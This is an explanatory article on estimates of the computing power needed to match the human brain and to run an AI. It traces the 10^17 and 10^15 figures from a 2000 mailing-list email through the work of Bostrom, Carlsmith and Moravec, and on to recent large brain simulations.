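# How much computing does human-level intelligence need? The estimates of 10^17 operations per second for the brain and 10^15 for a seed AI

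## What was claimed in 2000, and what do the numbers measure?

Since at least the 1970s, people have tried to express the power of the human brain in the units used for computers, usually elementary steps of computation per second. They wanted to learn how fast a computer would have to be to do what a human mind does, given the right software. In the late 1990s alone, estimates ranged from 10^14 to 10^20 steps per second, a millionfold difference. They disagree partly because how neurons process information is poorly understood, but also in good part because people counted different things and gave the results the same name.

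The two estimates come from an email that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), sent to the Extropians mailing list on 13 April 2000. The list's members were enthusiasts for nanotechnology, AI and human enhancement. Yudkowsky estimated that the human brain performs 10^17 (a hundred million billion) operations per second, and thought that a "reasonably intelligent AI" could run on 10^15 (a million billion) or fewer.

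### The exchange of 12–13 April 2000

On 12 April, Spudboy100 (2000), in *>Om*, copied a New Scientist article to the list. The article, by the science writer Mark Buchanan, reported the physicist Apoorva Patel's proposal that enzymes copy DNA using a quantum search. Buchanan wrote about DNA and proteins and did not discuss neurons or thinking, but Brian Atkins, another list member, took the article as bad news for AI. He had just begun to hope that the computers of the next five to ten years could run an AI. He feared that if a real brain depended on quantum effects, programmers would have to simulate those as well.

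Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: >Om*, answered the next afternoon that a discovery of this sort could not make AI any harder, because the brain already worked that way before anyone found out. The discovery would only correct people's estimates.

He then questioned whether quantum effects mattered for AI at all. He thought the brain might need them for qualia, the felt qualities of experience such as the look of red, but not for intelligence. This opinion, for which he gave no argument, allowed him to leave open whether human intelligence used 10^17 "qops" or "just" 10^17 "flops". Either way, he thought 10^15 flops or less should be enough for an AI. A qop is a quantum operation, one elementary step applied to one or a few qubits. A qubit is a two-state quantum system that can be in a superposition of both states and entangled with others.

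The word "just" suggests that Yudkowsky valued a quantum operation more highly than an ordinary one. Yet he gave 10^17 for both, which would be an odd coincidence if anybody had counted quantum steps in a brain. He probably took a familiar figure for ordinary operations and changed the unit. List members already had reasons to doubt the quantum version. *Re: No Human Quantum Brains* (Clements, 2000) shows that two months earlier Robin Hanson had circulated a notice from the journal Science about calculations that were evidence against quantum theories of consciousness.

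Yudkowsky gave two reasons for the lower figure, though both are thin. He was not sure that neurons are the basic level of human intelligence, except possibly for storing memories. He also wrote that 10^15 "should be sufficient" if the neuroscientist William Calvin was right that columns, vertical groups of neurons in the cerebral cortex, work as single units. Neither reason comes with any arithmetic, and the message has no source or derivation for 10^17 either.

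Another member, Paul Hughes, had pressed Yudkowsky on this point the summer before. Hughes objected that nobody could claim to know what a human-level AI would require, since nobody had built one. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Neurons vs. Transistors*, pointed to his own published design for an AI. Hughes had read it and was not satisfied, since a design does not show that the thing will work. A later message in the thread, *Re: Neurons vs. Transistors* (1999), quotes Yudkowsky's answer that he had "some kind of vague idea" of what building it would take, and that the estimate might be wrong. The 10^15 figure from the following April is best read as a designer's guess about a design he had not yet built.

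### Operations, FLOP and FLOP/s

An operation is one elementary step of computation, but authors differ on what they count as elementary. In an ordinary computer, it may be adding two whole numbers, comparing them, or moving a number from one place in memory to another. The term floating-point operation, or FLOP, is narrower and means one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored with a limited number of digits. Multiplying 3.14 by 2.72 is one FLOP. Multiplying each of three signals by its own weight and adding the results takes three multiplications and two additions, or five FLOP.

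FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a rate. A machine that computes that weighted sum a hundred times a second runs at 500 FLOP/s. The email's figure for the brain is a hundred times its figure for the AI, a difference of two orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

Yudkowsky left out the words "per second", but it makes sense to read both of his numbers as rates. Engineers often write FLOPS for floating-point operations per second, so his "flops" may already mean that, and other posts to the list explicitly gave the same brain figure as a rate. He was also loose about the type of operation, giving the AI's figure as 10^15 "flops" and two sentences later as 10^15 "ops". Witham (1997) had been more careful in *Brain on the Back of an Envelope*. He estimated the brain at 10^15 operations per second, the same number Yudkowsky gave for the AI, and added that these were "not necessarily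 floating point".

FLOP/s measures how fast a computer works, and multiplying it by time gives the total number of operations, in FLOP. A computer running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 10^20 FLOP in a day and about 3 × 10^22 in a year. An AI's computing needs are measured in both ways. Running compute is the rate needed to operate the finished system, in FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to produce the system by machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples. This total is the same whether training takes a month on a large computer or years on a small one.

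The April 2000 email covers only the computing needed to run an AI, not the computing needed to create one. This omission fit Yudkowsky's plans, because he did not expect to create an AI through machine learning on a vast scale. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky 1999) says that building an AI mainly requires human labour, in the form of "original, brilliant coding and architectural design". In the plan, AIs also use computing power to discover useful rules and improve their own code, but it does not estimate the total required.

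Even for running an AI, a rate in FLOP/s mostly determines speed. If a program needs 10^17 FLOP/s to think as fast as a person, then on a machine of 10^15 FLOP/s with enough memory it would run a hundred times more slowly, and eight hours of work would take about 33 days. Nine days before the exchange with Atkins, Billy Brown asked on the list what use a human-level AI would be if it ran a million times slower than a human. At that speed, one day's thought would take about 2,700 years. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Hofstadter Symposium*, thought it would be very useful because it could slowly rewrite its own code, it would run faster on next year's hardware, and its makers would know that they had solved the problem of intelligence. A claim that AI is "possible" on 10^15 FLOP/s therefore needs to specify a speed. Yudkowsky gave none, and the natural assumption is human speed or something near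 it.

### How intelligent is "reasonably intelligent"?

The email is also vague about what 10^15 operations per second would make possible. The sentence before the figure concerns a seed AI, a term that LessWrong's *Seed AI* credits to Yudkowsky and defines as an AI that improves itself by repeatedly rewriting its own source code without human help. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Is an SI possible with todays hardware?*, gave the list a scale of minds with a seed AI at the lowest level, "a lot dumber than human", and ordinary people one level above. In the *Plan*, too, a seed AI starts below human level and becomes more intelligent and efficient by redesigning itself.

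If the 10^15 is for a machine of that kind, Yudkowsky made the modest claim that a mind well short of human needs a hundredth of a human brain's computing. But the remark about Calvin's columns fits poorly with this reading. If columns are the working units of human thought, a computer has fewer units to imitate, and the saving would apply even to an AI as able as a person. "Reasonably intelligent" could describe either machine. The stronger claim, that human-level ability needs only a hundredth of the brain's figure, is more interesting to test, but Yudkowsky did not clearly make it.

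### One number for three questions

People have used a single figure for the brain to answer three questions that can have very different answers: how much computing the brain does, how much a faithful simulation of it would need, and how much an AI of equal ability would need.

We can measure what the brain does by counting physical events. In *Brain limits*, Ralph Merkle counted "Ranvier ops", the one-millimetre jumps by which an impulse travels along an insulated nerve fibre. From the energy each jump uses, he calculated that a brain running on 10 watts can make at most 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. These jumps are operations in a sense, but they are not additions or multiplications, and we can't work out from their number alone how many FLOP would replace one jump.

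A faithful simulation must reproduce those events in whatever detail turns out to matter, and each event may take many computer steps. Leitl (1997), in *UPLOAD*, estimated 10^20 operations per second, assuming 10^11 neurons, 10^4 synapses (junctions between neurons) per neuron, and 100 operations per synapse every millisecond. The estimate depends heavily on the level of detail. Ray Kurzweil's *SingularityisNear Appendix* gives 10^16 calculations per second for a functional simulation, which reproduces what each brain region accomplishes, and 10^19 for one that follows the important nonlinearities in every neuron and connection. The second figure is the product of 10^11 neurons, 10^3 connections per neuron, 10^2 transactions per second per connection, and 10^3 calculations per transaction.

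An AI of equal ability need not copy the brain. A person who multiplies two ten-digit numbers on paper keeps many neurons busy for minutes, while a pocket calculator gets the same answer in very few steps. Brain-equivalent compute is the FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer to match the brain's performance at its tasks, given the right software. Moravec (1998) had this kind of equivalence in mind in *Power and Presence*, where he rated brains by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour. Scaling up from the retina, he put the human brain at 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), or 10^14 instructions per second.

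This figure is not necessarily lower than the computing needed for a simulation, because a badly designed AI could waste huge amounts of computing. Yudkowsky's *Plan* includes such an AI as a fallback, a "brute force" seed AI that would make up for its lack of intelligence with wider searches on extremely powerful future computers. He modeled it on Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov by examining far more moves than he did.

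The comparison in the April email mixes these questions. Yudkowsky wrote of what human intelligence "uses", as if the brain performed 10^17 operations per second. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) treated 10^17 as the computing power needed to simulate every neuron, and as an upper bound. On Bostrom's reading, a lower number for an AI is no surprise, since its designers need only find a method that takes less computing than simulating every neuron. If 10^17 were instead the least computing that could produce human abilities by any method, no human-level AI could run at full speed on 10^15. So the claim is hard to judge without knowing how people arrived at 10^17.

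### Why the figure mattered, and how long it had been around

Members of the list cared about these numbers because they could use them to estimate when computers would be as fast as a brain. The calculation also required the speed of present computers and Moore's law, which in the loose form common at the time had computing power doubling every eighteen months or two years. Witham remembered making such an estimate in the late 1970s.

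Yudkowsky himself had used the same reasoning and the 10^17 figure on the list more than three years before the exchange with Atkins. *Nanotechnology* (Yudkowsky, 1996) contains his letter to someone whom Fortune magazine had interviewed on the subject. He wrote that the human brain "is thought to require 10^17 operations/second", without saying who thought so, and put current computers at 10^12. The gap is a factor of 100,000, or about 17 doublings, which at eighteen months each take 25 years and lead to late 2021. He added three years in which machines would do the research and each doubling would take half as long as the one before. This gave a date of about 2025 for the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence. In the same letter he called these arguments "actually totally implausible".

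On that schedule, each factor of ten in the brain figure shifts the date by five years. Replacing 10^17 with 10^15 therefore brings the hardware forward from 2021 to 2011, close to the end of the period in which Atkins had hoped to see an AI running. In December 1999, Hook (1999) noted in *Re: Blue Gene* that IBM's planned supercomputer Blue Gene would run at 10^15 operations per second, "only two orders of magnitude" below what "various people" gave for the brain. He concluded that software, not hardware, was now the obstacle. Yudkowsky did not mention Blue Gene in April, but if his lower figure was right, this already planned machine would have been fast enough for a seed AI.

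Both inputs to the calculation were uncertain. Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest*, denied that computer power was doubling every two years and pointed out that memory speeds were hardly rising. Leitl's estimate of 10^20 for the brain and Witham's of 10^15 appeared on the list within a single year, and they differ by the equivalent of 25 years of Moore's law.

Of these competing figures, 10^17 persisted, though people tended to repeat it without its derivation. Bostrom's paper does derive it, but the paper's copyright date is 1997, so it cannot have been the source for the 1996 letter. In February 2002, Michael forwarded a discussion from another forum under the title *Meaning of life and calculating the human brain's computing power*. One participant had again put the brain's raw power at around 10^17 operations per second, and another replied, "I'm interested to know how you got to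 that number."

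## How does counting neurons and synapses lead to 10^17 operations per second?

A neuron fires by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, down its output fibre to thousands of synapses, where it makes other neurons slightly more or less likely to fire. The arrival of one spike at one synapse is called a synaptic event. The usual way to reach 10^17 operations per second is to estimate how many synaptic events happen in the brain each second and multiply by an assumed number of operations per event.

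Bostrom did this in a few lines. He gave the brain about 10^11 neurons with about 5 × 10^3 synapses each. He supposed that signals cross each synapse about 10^2 times a second and carry "say, 5 bits" apiece, a bit being the information in one yes-or-no choice. The product is

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 10^2 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^17,

which he wrote as 10^17 operations per second. He thought the true value could not be much higher and might be much lower, because the brain seems to repeat itself a great deal. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together before their signal stands out from the noise, so many synaptic events carry the same message.

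The first three factors multiply to 5 × 10^16 synaptic events per second. Multiplying by the fourth, the number of bits per event, gives information in bits per second. Bostrom counted each bit as one operation but gave no reason for doing so.

Others have converted bits in the opposite direction. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes a 1996 estimate by Robert Freitas. Freitas divided 10^14 bits per second by 64, the number of bits in a supercomputer's standard number, to get about 10^12 operations per second. The same division would turn Bostrom's product into 4 × 10^15. Neither conversion is convincing, because a computer adds two numbers in one step whether they have 5 bits or 32. The number of bits determines how precisely each number is stored, but has little bearing on how many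 additions are needed.

### The four factors against later measurements

In 2009, Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain, which lowers the product by only 14 per cent. Synapses are harder to count because they are visible only under an electron microscope and begin to decay soon after death. Most estimates that Carlsmith found are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. Bostrom's 5 × 10^14 is well within that range.

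His figure of 100 signals a second is far too high. Neurons can fire that fast, and one type in slices of human cortex reached 338 spikes a second. But recordings from living brains mostly show rates between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these may be too high, because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 per cent of the neurons in the cat's visual cortex are nearly silent.

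Energy use provides a check on firing rates that does not depend on electrodes. Every spike uses energy, so the brain's energy supply limits how often its neurons can fire. On this basis, Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex fire 0.16 times a second on average, or 0.94 times if every uncertain energy requirement is set low. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and an average of 13 would take more than the whole body uses. The calculation covers only the cortex, which has less than a fifth of the brain's neurons, so the average for the entire brain is less certain, but it cannot be as high as 100. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spike a second, and the research group AI Impacts on 0.1 to 2.

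The assumed 5 bits are close to a 2015 estimate by Bartol and colleagues that a synapse holds at least 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish 26 different strengths. But those 4.7 bits are stored in how strongly the synapse passes signals on, whereas the spike itself either arrives or doesn't. Other estimates of the stored information run from a quarter of a bit to 5 bits, and Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for a computer model. Sharma (2026) confuses the units in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, giving each synapse 4.7 "distinguishable states", which would amount to only 2.2 bits.

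With one signal per second and one operation per signal, Bostrom's product becomes

10^11 × (5 × 10^3) × 1 × 1 = 5 × 10^14.

This is half of what Yudkowsky allowed for his AI. A realistic firing rate lowers the brain estimate by the factor of a hundred that he put between the brain and the AI, without any assumption about Calvin's columns. The new product is also very uncertain. It would be 10^16 with 10^15 synapses and ten spikes a second, and 10^13 with 10^14 synapses and one spike every ten seconds.

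Bostrom gave a partial defence in a note. He treated 100 signals a second as equivalent to a simulation with 10-millisecond steps. On this reading, the computer updates each synapse 100 times a second, whether or not a spike has arrived. He conceded that 1-millisecond steps would raise the estimate tenfold, but kept his figure because he suspected that the other factors were too high.

A simulation that visits all 10^14 to 10^15 synapses every millisecond makes 10^17 to 10^18 visits a second. But a programmer can avoid nearly all of them, since a synapse with a fixed strength and no incoming spike needs no update. The cortical simulator that Ananthanarayanan and colleagues described in 2009 updates its neurons at every step but its synapses only when a spike arrives. So a wasteful program may need 10^17 operations per second, but simulating the brain's signals doesn't require that many.

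Many people have published versions of this multiplication. In 1989, Merkle multiplied 10^15 synapses by ten impulses a second and got 10^16. In 2017, the physicist Max Tegmark multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^4 connections and one firing per second and got 10^15. Carlsmith found results from 10^12 to 10^17 and traced most of the variation to the synapse count and the firing rate. Nearly all of these estimates assume that a synaptic event is worth about one simple unit of computation, so they would share any error in that assumption and don't independently confirm each other.

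### Carlsmith's mechanistic method

Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who consulted more than 30 experts, tried to argue for the step that others had assumed. His "mechanistic method" estimates how many FLOP/s a computer would need to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the brain's tasks. That amount should be enough, though a cleverer design might need less. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many bricks are enough for a bridge but not the fewest that would work.

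Simulating everything inside a neuron would be hugely expensive, so the method needs a rule for what to leave out. Carlsmith's rule is that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's tasks only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that receives and sends the right signals can ignore the rest of the cell's chemistry. The total then has four parts:

FLOP/s for the brain = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signalling.

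**Synaptic transmission.** The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 1 spike a second, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events per second. Carlsmith's low estimate allows one FLOP per event. A spike changes the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can represent this with one addition. It doesn't have to multiply, because a spike is all or nothing.

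When a spike arrives, a real synapse releases its chemical messenger only with a certain probability, which is below 0.1 at some synapses and above 0.9 at others. The effect on the receiving cell then rises and fades over several milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this rise and fall. Carlsmith used 100 FLOP per event as his high figure, to cover Sarpeshkar's number and leave a margin for anything Carlsmith might have missed. The range for transmission is therefore 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

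The computer must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives, perhaps once a second, while a typical simulation recalculates each neuron's state a thousand times a second or more. The neurons therefore require roughly as many updates per second in total as the synapses.

The number of operations then depends on the model of the neuron. The simplest model is the unit used in artificial neural networks, which adds up its inputs and passes on the total if it is positive. In 2003 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich proposed a model with two equations that reproduces many firing patterns of real neurons. The much older Hodgkin–Huxley model simulates the electric currents through the cell's membrane that produce the spike.

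| Model of the neuron | Cost per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of an artificial neural network | 1 FLOP every 10 ms | 10^13 |
| Izhikevich's model | 13 FLOP every 1 ms | about 10^15 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley model | 120 FLOP every 0.1 ms | about 10^17 |

Carlsmith used the top and bottom rows as his limits and thought the Hodgkin–Huxley model was more than the brain's tasks require. Constantly recalculating the model may also be unnecessary. Sarpeshkar seems to have counted one millisecond of the model for each spike. At one spike a second per neuron, the whole brain would need about 10^14 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the figure in the table.

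Experience changes the strength of synapses, and a computer that can learn whatever a brain can learn has to reproduce these changes. Some of them are too rare to require much computation. In adult mice, only 3 to 5 per cent of the small spines that carry synapses disappeared and formed over two weeks. For the frequent changes, Carlsmith looked at how much computation known learning rules require. Hebbian rules, which adjust a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it, take perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. The standard method for training artificial networks roughly doubles the computation needed to run one. A more elaborate model of the synapse by Benna and Fusi, with several variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

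Based on these examples, he allowed another 1 to 100 FLOP per synaptic event, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He considered learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method, because nobody knows how the brain learns. Konrad Kording, one of the neuroscientists he interviewed, suggested that the brain may also adjust its ion channels, the tiny gates in the cell membrane, which far outnumber the synapses. If it does, learning would need more FLOP/s than he allowed.

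Neurons also release slower-acting chemicals that drift through the tissue and affect groups of cells, and the brain's other cells, the glia, send signals too. Carlsmith added no operations for these signals. They matter to behaviour, but most act slowly, rarely or without a precise target. By one estimate, a nerve ending takes about 400 spikes to release one packet of one such chemical. Some star-shaped glial cells respond within about 120 milliseconds of activity in nearby neurons, but other glial signals take seconds.

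At this level of precision, the total has the same range as its largest components, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The estimate for synaptic transmission spans a factor of 10,000 because the number of synapses is uncertain by a factor of 10, the firing rate by another factor of 10, and the FLOP per event by a factor of 100. Better measurements could narrow the first two ranges. Measuring more spikes will not narrow the range for FLOP per event, because that number, like the choice of neuron model, depends on which details the brain needs to function.

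Bostrom's 10^17 is the same as Carlsmith's upper limit, but they calculated it differently. Bostrom assumed too many signals and hardly any computing for each one, while Carlsmith assumes at most 10^15 events per second and allows up to 100 FLOP for each.

### Does a neuron do more than add up its inputs?

The models in the table that need the least computing treat a neuron as a single point where all inputs meet. Real neurons receive most of their input on dendrites, branches that grow out of the cell body, and these branches also do some processing. Two inputs that arrive together on one branch can have a combined effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects. A branch can also produce its own spikes. In one set of recordings from living animals, Moore and colleagues (2017) found that dendrites spiked five times as often as cell bodies during deep sleep and ten times as often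 during exploration.

Dendrites need not add much to the computing. Carlsmith compares two model neurons, each with 1,000 inputs. The first adds all its inputs, at one FLOP each, and applies a final calculation of 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. The second has ten branches. Each branch adds 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP calculation, and the cell body then combines the ten results in the same way, for a total of 1,120 FLOP, or 11 per cent more. A neuron cannot have more branches than inputs, so even in the extreme case the total rises only about elevenfold. Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested this argument.

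The argument is weaker for an efficient program that computes only when a spike arrives. A neuron with 1,000 inputs, each active once a second, receives one spike per millisecond on average, which takes one addition to process. If the neuron also has 100 branches, and the program must process each one every millisecond at 10 FLOP, the total rises from 1 FLOP per millisecond to about 1,000. The same branches would only double the computation in a program that already processes every input every millisecond.

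The most striking evidence that neurons are complicated comes from a study by Beniaguev and colleagues, released as a preprint in 2020 and published in a journal in 2021. They trained artificial neural networks to predict, millisecond by millisecond, how a detailed computer model of a large neuron from the fifth layer of the cortex would respond to random signals at its synapses. A network with seven layers of 128 channels each predicted the timing of spikes very well and accounted for 94.6 per cent of the variation in the cell's voltage. When the researchers removed the effects of NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. Most of the difficulty therefore came from these receptors, which respond to the cell's voltage as well as to the incoming chemical.

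Carlsmith calculated that the preprint's seven-layer network needs about 10 million multiplications, each with an addition, per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for one neuron. For 10^11 neurons this comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times Bostrom's figure.

There are good reasons not to take this as the brain's requirement. Beniaguev and colleagues called the size of their network an upper limit, since a smaller one might do the same job. The network also imitated a computer model of a neuron, and it is unclear how well that model matches a living cell. Most importantly, predicting exactly what a neuron does is harder than performing its function in the brain. Carlsmith points out that a supercomputer is useful for predicting a hurricane, but this does not mean that a hurricane can do whatever a supercomputer can.

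Experiments can give some indication of how much precision the brain's tasks demand. In a large simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman, changing one spike among millions reorganised the firing of the entire network within half a second. Real neurons are noisy, and their spikes shift in time without disrupting thought, so a model that gets every spike right is probably more exact than it has to be. Some tasks do depend on precise timing, however, such as when barn owls locate sounds by differences in spike timing of a millisecond or less.

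Researchers know what a few small neural circuits do, so they can check which details matter to the task. In crabs and their relatives, about 30 neurons produce the rhythms that drive the stomach muscles. In 2004, Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of this circuit and found that very different settings of the cells and synapses gave nearly the same rhythm. A computer could therefore reproduce the rhythm without copying any particular neuron exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that some of its biological detail helps it switch smoothly between modes of operation, which most computer models cannot do. A model tested in only one condition can thus look adequate when it is not.

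Nobody can run this kind of check on most of the brain, because the purpose of most of its circuits is unknown. We therefore can't conclude from the seven-layer network that the brain needs 10^21 FLOP/s, or from the successes of simple models that 10^15 is enough. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a direct test, which is to teach a single living neuron to do something that a network the size of the seven-layer one can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron succeeded, that would be strong evidence that estimates of a few thousand FLOP/s per neuron are too low. Paul Christiano, another adviser on Carlsmith's report, strongly doubted that it would succeed.

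### What more biological detail costs

Anyone who thinks that simple neurons leave out something essential can add detail, and the figure then has no natural ceiling. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom showed this in a 2008 study of whole brain emulation, the project of copying a particular brain into a computer. Carlsmith gives their estimates for several levels of detail:

| What the computer follows | FLOP/s |
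|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Chemical concentrations inside cells | 10^25 |
| States of protein complexes | 10^27 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 |

These numbers are rough. Carlsmith noticed that the method used for the other rows would give 10^19 for individual spikes, not 10^18. The 2007 workshop behind the study held an informal poll of its participants, who were already interested in copying brains. Most expected an emulation to need a level between the second row and the third, which differ by a factor of ten million.

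Bostrom met the same problem in a 2005 postscript to his own paper, where he discussed Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate a cortical column of 10,000 detailed neurons in real time on a computer of 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s. He estimated that simulating a whole brain at that level of detail would take about 2 × 10^19 operations per second, more than a hundred times the 10^17 that he had said the true value could not much exceed. Even this estimate seems too low, because it assumes a million columns, or 10^10 neurons. With the 10^11 neurons of his original calculation, it would be 2 × 10^20. His limit of 10^17 therefore holds only if simple models of neurons are assumed to be enough.

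The question was still open seventeen years after Sandberg and Bostrom's study. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists glial cells, slow chemical signals and particular proteins among the features whose importance is poorly understood. It also requires an emulation to behave like the brain for the same internal reasons, whereas Carlsmith asks only that a computer do the brain's tasks. The lower rows of the table apply to the stricter standard, so they are little help in estimating what an AI requires.

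Meanwhile, the largest simulations have reached the size of a human brain, if not its complexity. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe their own run on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine and two earlier ones:

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex, detailed neurons | 9 million | 26 billion | Fugaku, 145,728 nodes |
| Digital Brain, human scale | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 graphics processors |
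| CerebroSim, human scale | 86 billion | 100 trillion | LineShine, 18,432 nodes |

CerebroSim has the full number of neurons, but each one is very simple. It adds up its inputs, slowly loses charge and fires at a threshold. The strengths of connections between brain regions come from brain scans, but the strengths of individual synapses are set at random and never change, so the simulated brain cannot learn. Feng and colleagues designed it to reproduce the activity of a resting brain, both healthy and epileptic. It performs no task, so it cannot show whether neurons this simple would be enough for thought.

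During the run, LineShine sustained 24.44 × 10^15 FLOP/s, about a quarter of 10^17. This was the machine's speed, and the speed needed to keep pace with a living brain depends on how much brain activity the run simulated. The main computation took about 2,900 seconds, or 48 minutes, and used 7 × 10^19 FLOP in total. If it simulated one second of brain activity, keeping pace would take 7 × 10^19 FLOP/s by the same method. If it simulated 100 seconds, keeping pace would take 7 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

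Other simulations vary widely in speed. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that a model of one human hemisphere, with millions of neurons and billions of synapses, takes about six days to run on clusters with 120 processors. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (2026) cites a hardware design called neuroAIx that runs a small circuit of the cortex 20 times faster than real time.

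The large simulations are limited by moving data rather than by arithmetic. CerebroSim used only about 1 per cent of the 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s that the LineShine nodes in the run could in theory perform. Delivering a spike means looking up thousands of synapses scattered across memory and doing very little computation on each, so processors spend most of their time waiting for data. Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that memory and the connections between processors are now the main hardware limits on simulating mammalian brains in general.

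Bostrom had expected speed, rather than memory, to be the bottleneck, because he allowed about one byte of memory per synapse and assumed that each synapse would carry 100 signals a second. At one signal a second, the brain he described would need about as many bytes of memory as operations per second, but LineShine has only one byte for every 200 FLOP/s. To cope with this shortage, CerebroSim can generate its synapses from a formula whenever a spike arrives instead of storing them. This works only because the synapses' strengths are random and fixed, and a simulated brain that had learned something would have to store them.

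Computing power is hardly an obstacle to simulating the smallest brains. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. A single modern processor could easily simulate its whole nervous system, even with fairly detailed neurons. Models of the worm now reproduce some specific behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. But in 2020 Stephen Larson, who works on simulating the worm, told Carlsmith that no model yet captured even half of what its nervous system does.

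## What do the retina, the brain's energy use and its communication suggest instead?

Counting synapses doesn't show how much computing each synaptic event is worth. We can avoid that question if engineers already know how to program a computer to do what some part of the nervous system does. We can then find how much computing the program needs and multiply by how many times larger the brain is than that part. Carlsmith calls this the functional method. The usual starting point is the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye.

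### Scaling up from the retina

In the retina, light-sensitive cells feed several layers of neurons, ending in about a million ganglion cells whose output fibres make up the optic nerve. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, assumed that each fibre carries a result for one patch of the image, such as the presence of an edge or of movement. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect either one, and the retina seems to process about ten images a second. The retina's work is then equivalent to

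10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec judged the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain. This allows each neuron only 1,000 instructions a second, which he acknowledged is probably too few to simulate it. His estimate was for efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

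Merkle made a similar calculation nine years earlier in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain* (1989). He also allowed 100 operations per detection (additions, in his case), but repeated them 100 times a second, which gives 10^10 additions per second for the retina. He then scaled up by number of neurons instead of by volume. The retina has 10^8 neurons and the brain has 10^10 to 10^12, which is 100 to 10,000 times as many, so his estimate for the brain is 10^12 to 10^14 additions per second.

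Merkle wrote that this agreed well with an earlier estimate of Moravec's, but the agreement is partly luck. Moravec's ten images a second combined with a ratio of 1,000, which is about right for 86 billion neurons, would give 10^12 operations per second, while Merkle's 100 repetitions a second combined with Moravec's ratio would give 10^15. Neither rate is obviously correct, since people cannot distinguish separate frames above about ten a second but notice flicker up to about 50 flashes a second.

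### The ratio of brain to retina

Even the size of the retina is in dispute. Moravec described it as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which makes at most 0.05 cubic centimetres. Rahul Sarpeshkar gives an area of 25 square centimetres and a thickness of 0.16 millimetres, or 0.4 cubic centimetres. The brain is then only about 4,000 times as large, and Moravec's estimate falls from 10^14 to 4 × 10^12. Carlsmith collected the ratios for other measures as well:

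| Basis of the ratio | Brain ÷ retina | Whole brain, from Moravec's 10^9 for the retina |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 |

Moravec defended comparing the retina with the brain by volume. He argued that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting neurons overstates the retina's share of the brain's computing. Anders Sandberg objected that the two tissues are built too differently to compare by volume, and preferred to count neurons.

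The cerebellum shows why neuron count is a poor measure of the brain's computing. It has about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons but only about 10 per cent of its mass. If computing were proportional to neuron count, the cerebellum would do about four-fifths of it. Yet some of the few people born without a cerebellum reportedly have only mild intellectual impairments, though other researchers dispute these reports.

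If synaptic events are the brain's unit of work, as the calculations behind 10^17 assume, the retina estimate should be scaled by the number of synapses. That gives the highest range in the table, 10^14 to 10^15, but it depends on the least reliable count. Carlsmith could not tell where Sarpeshkar got his figure of about a billion synapses in the retina.

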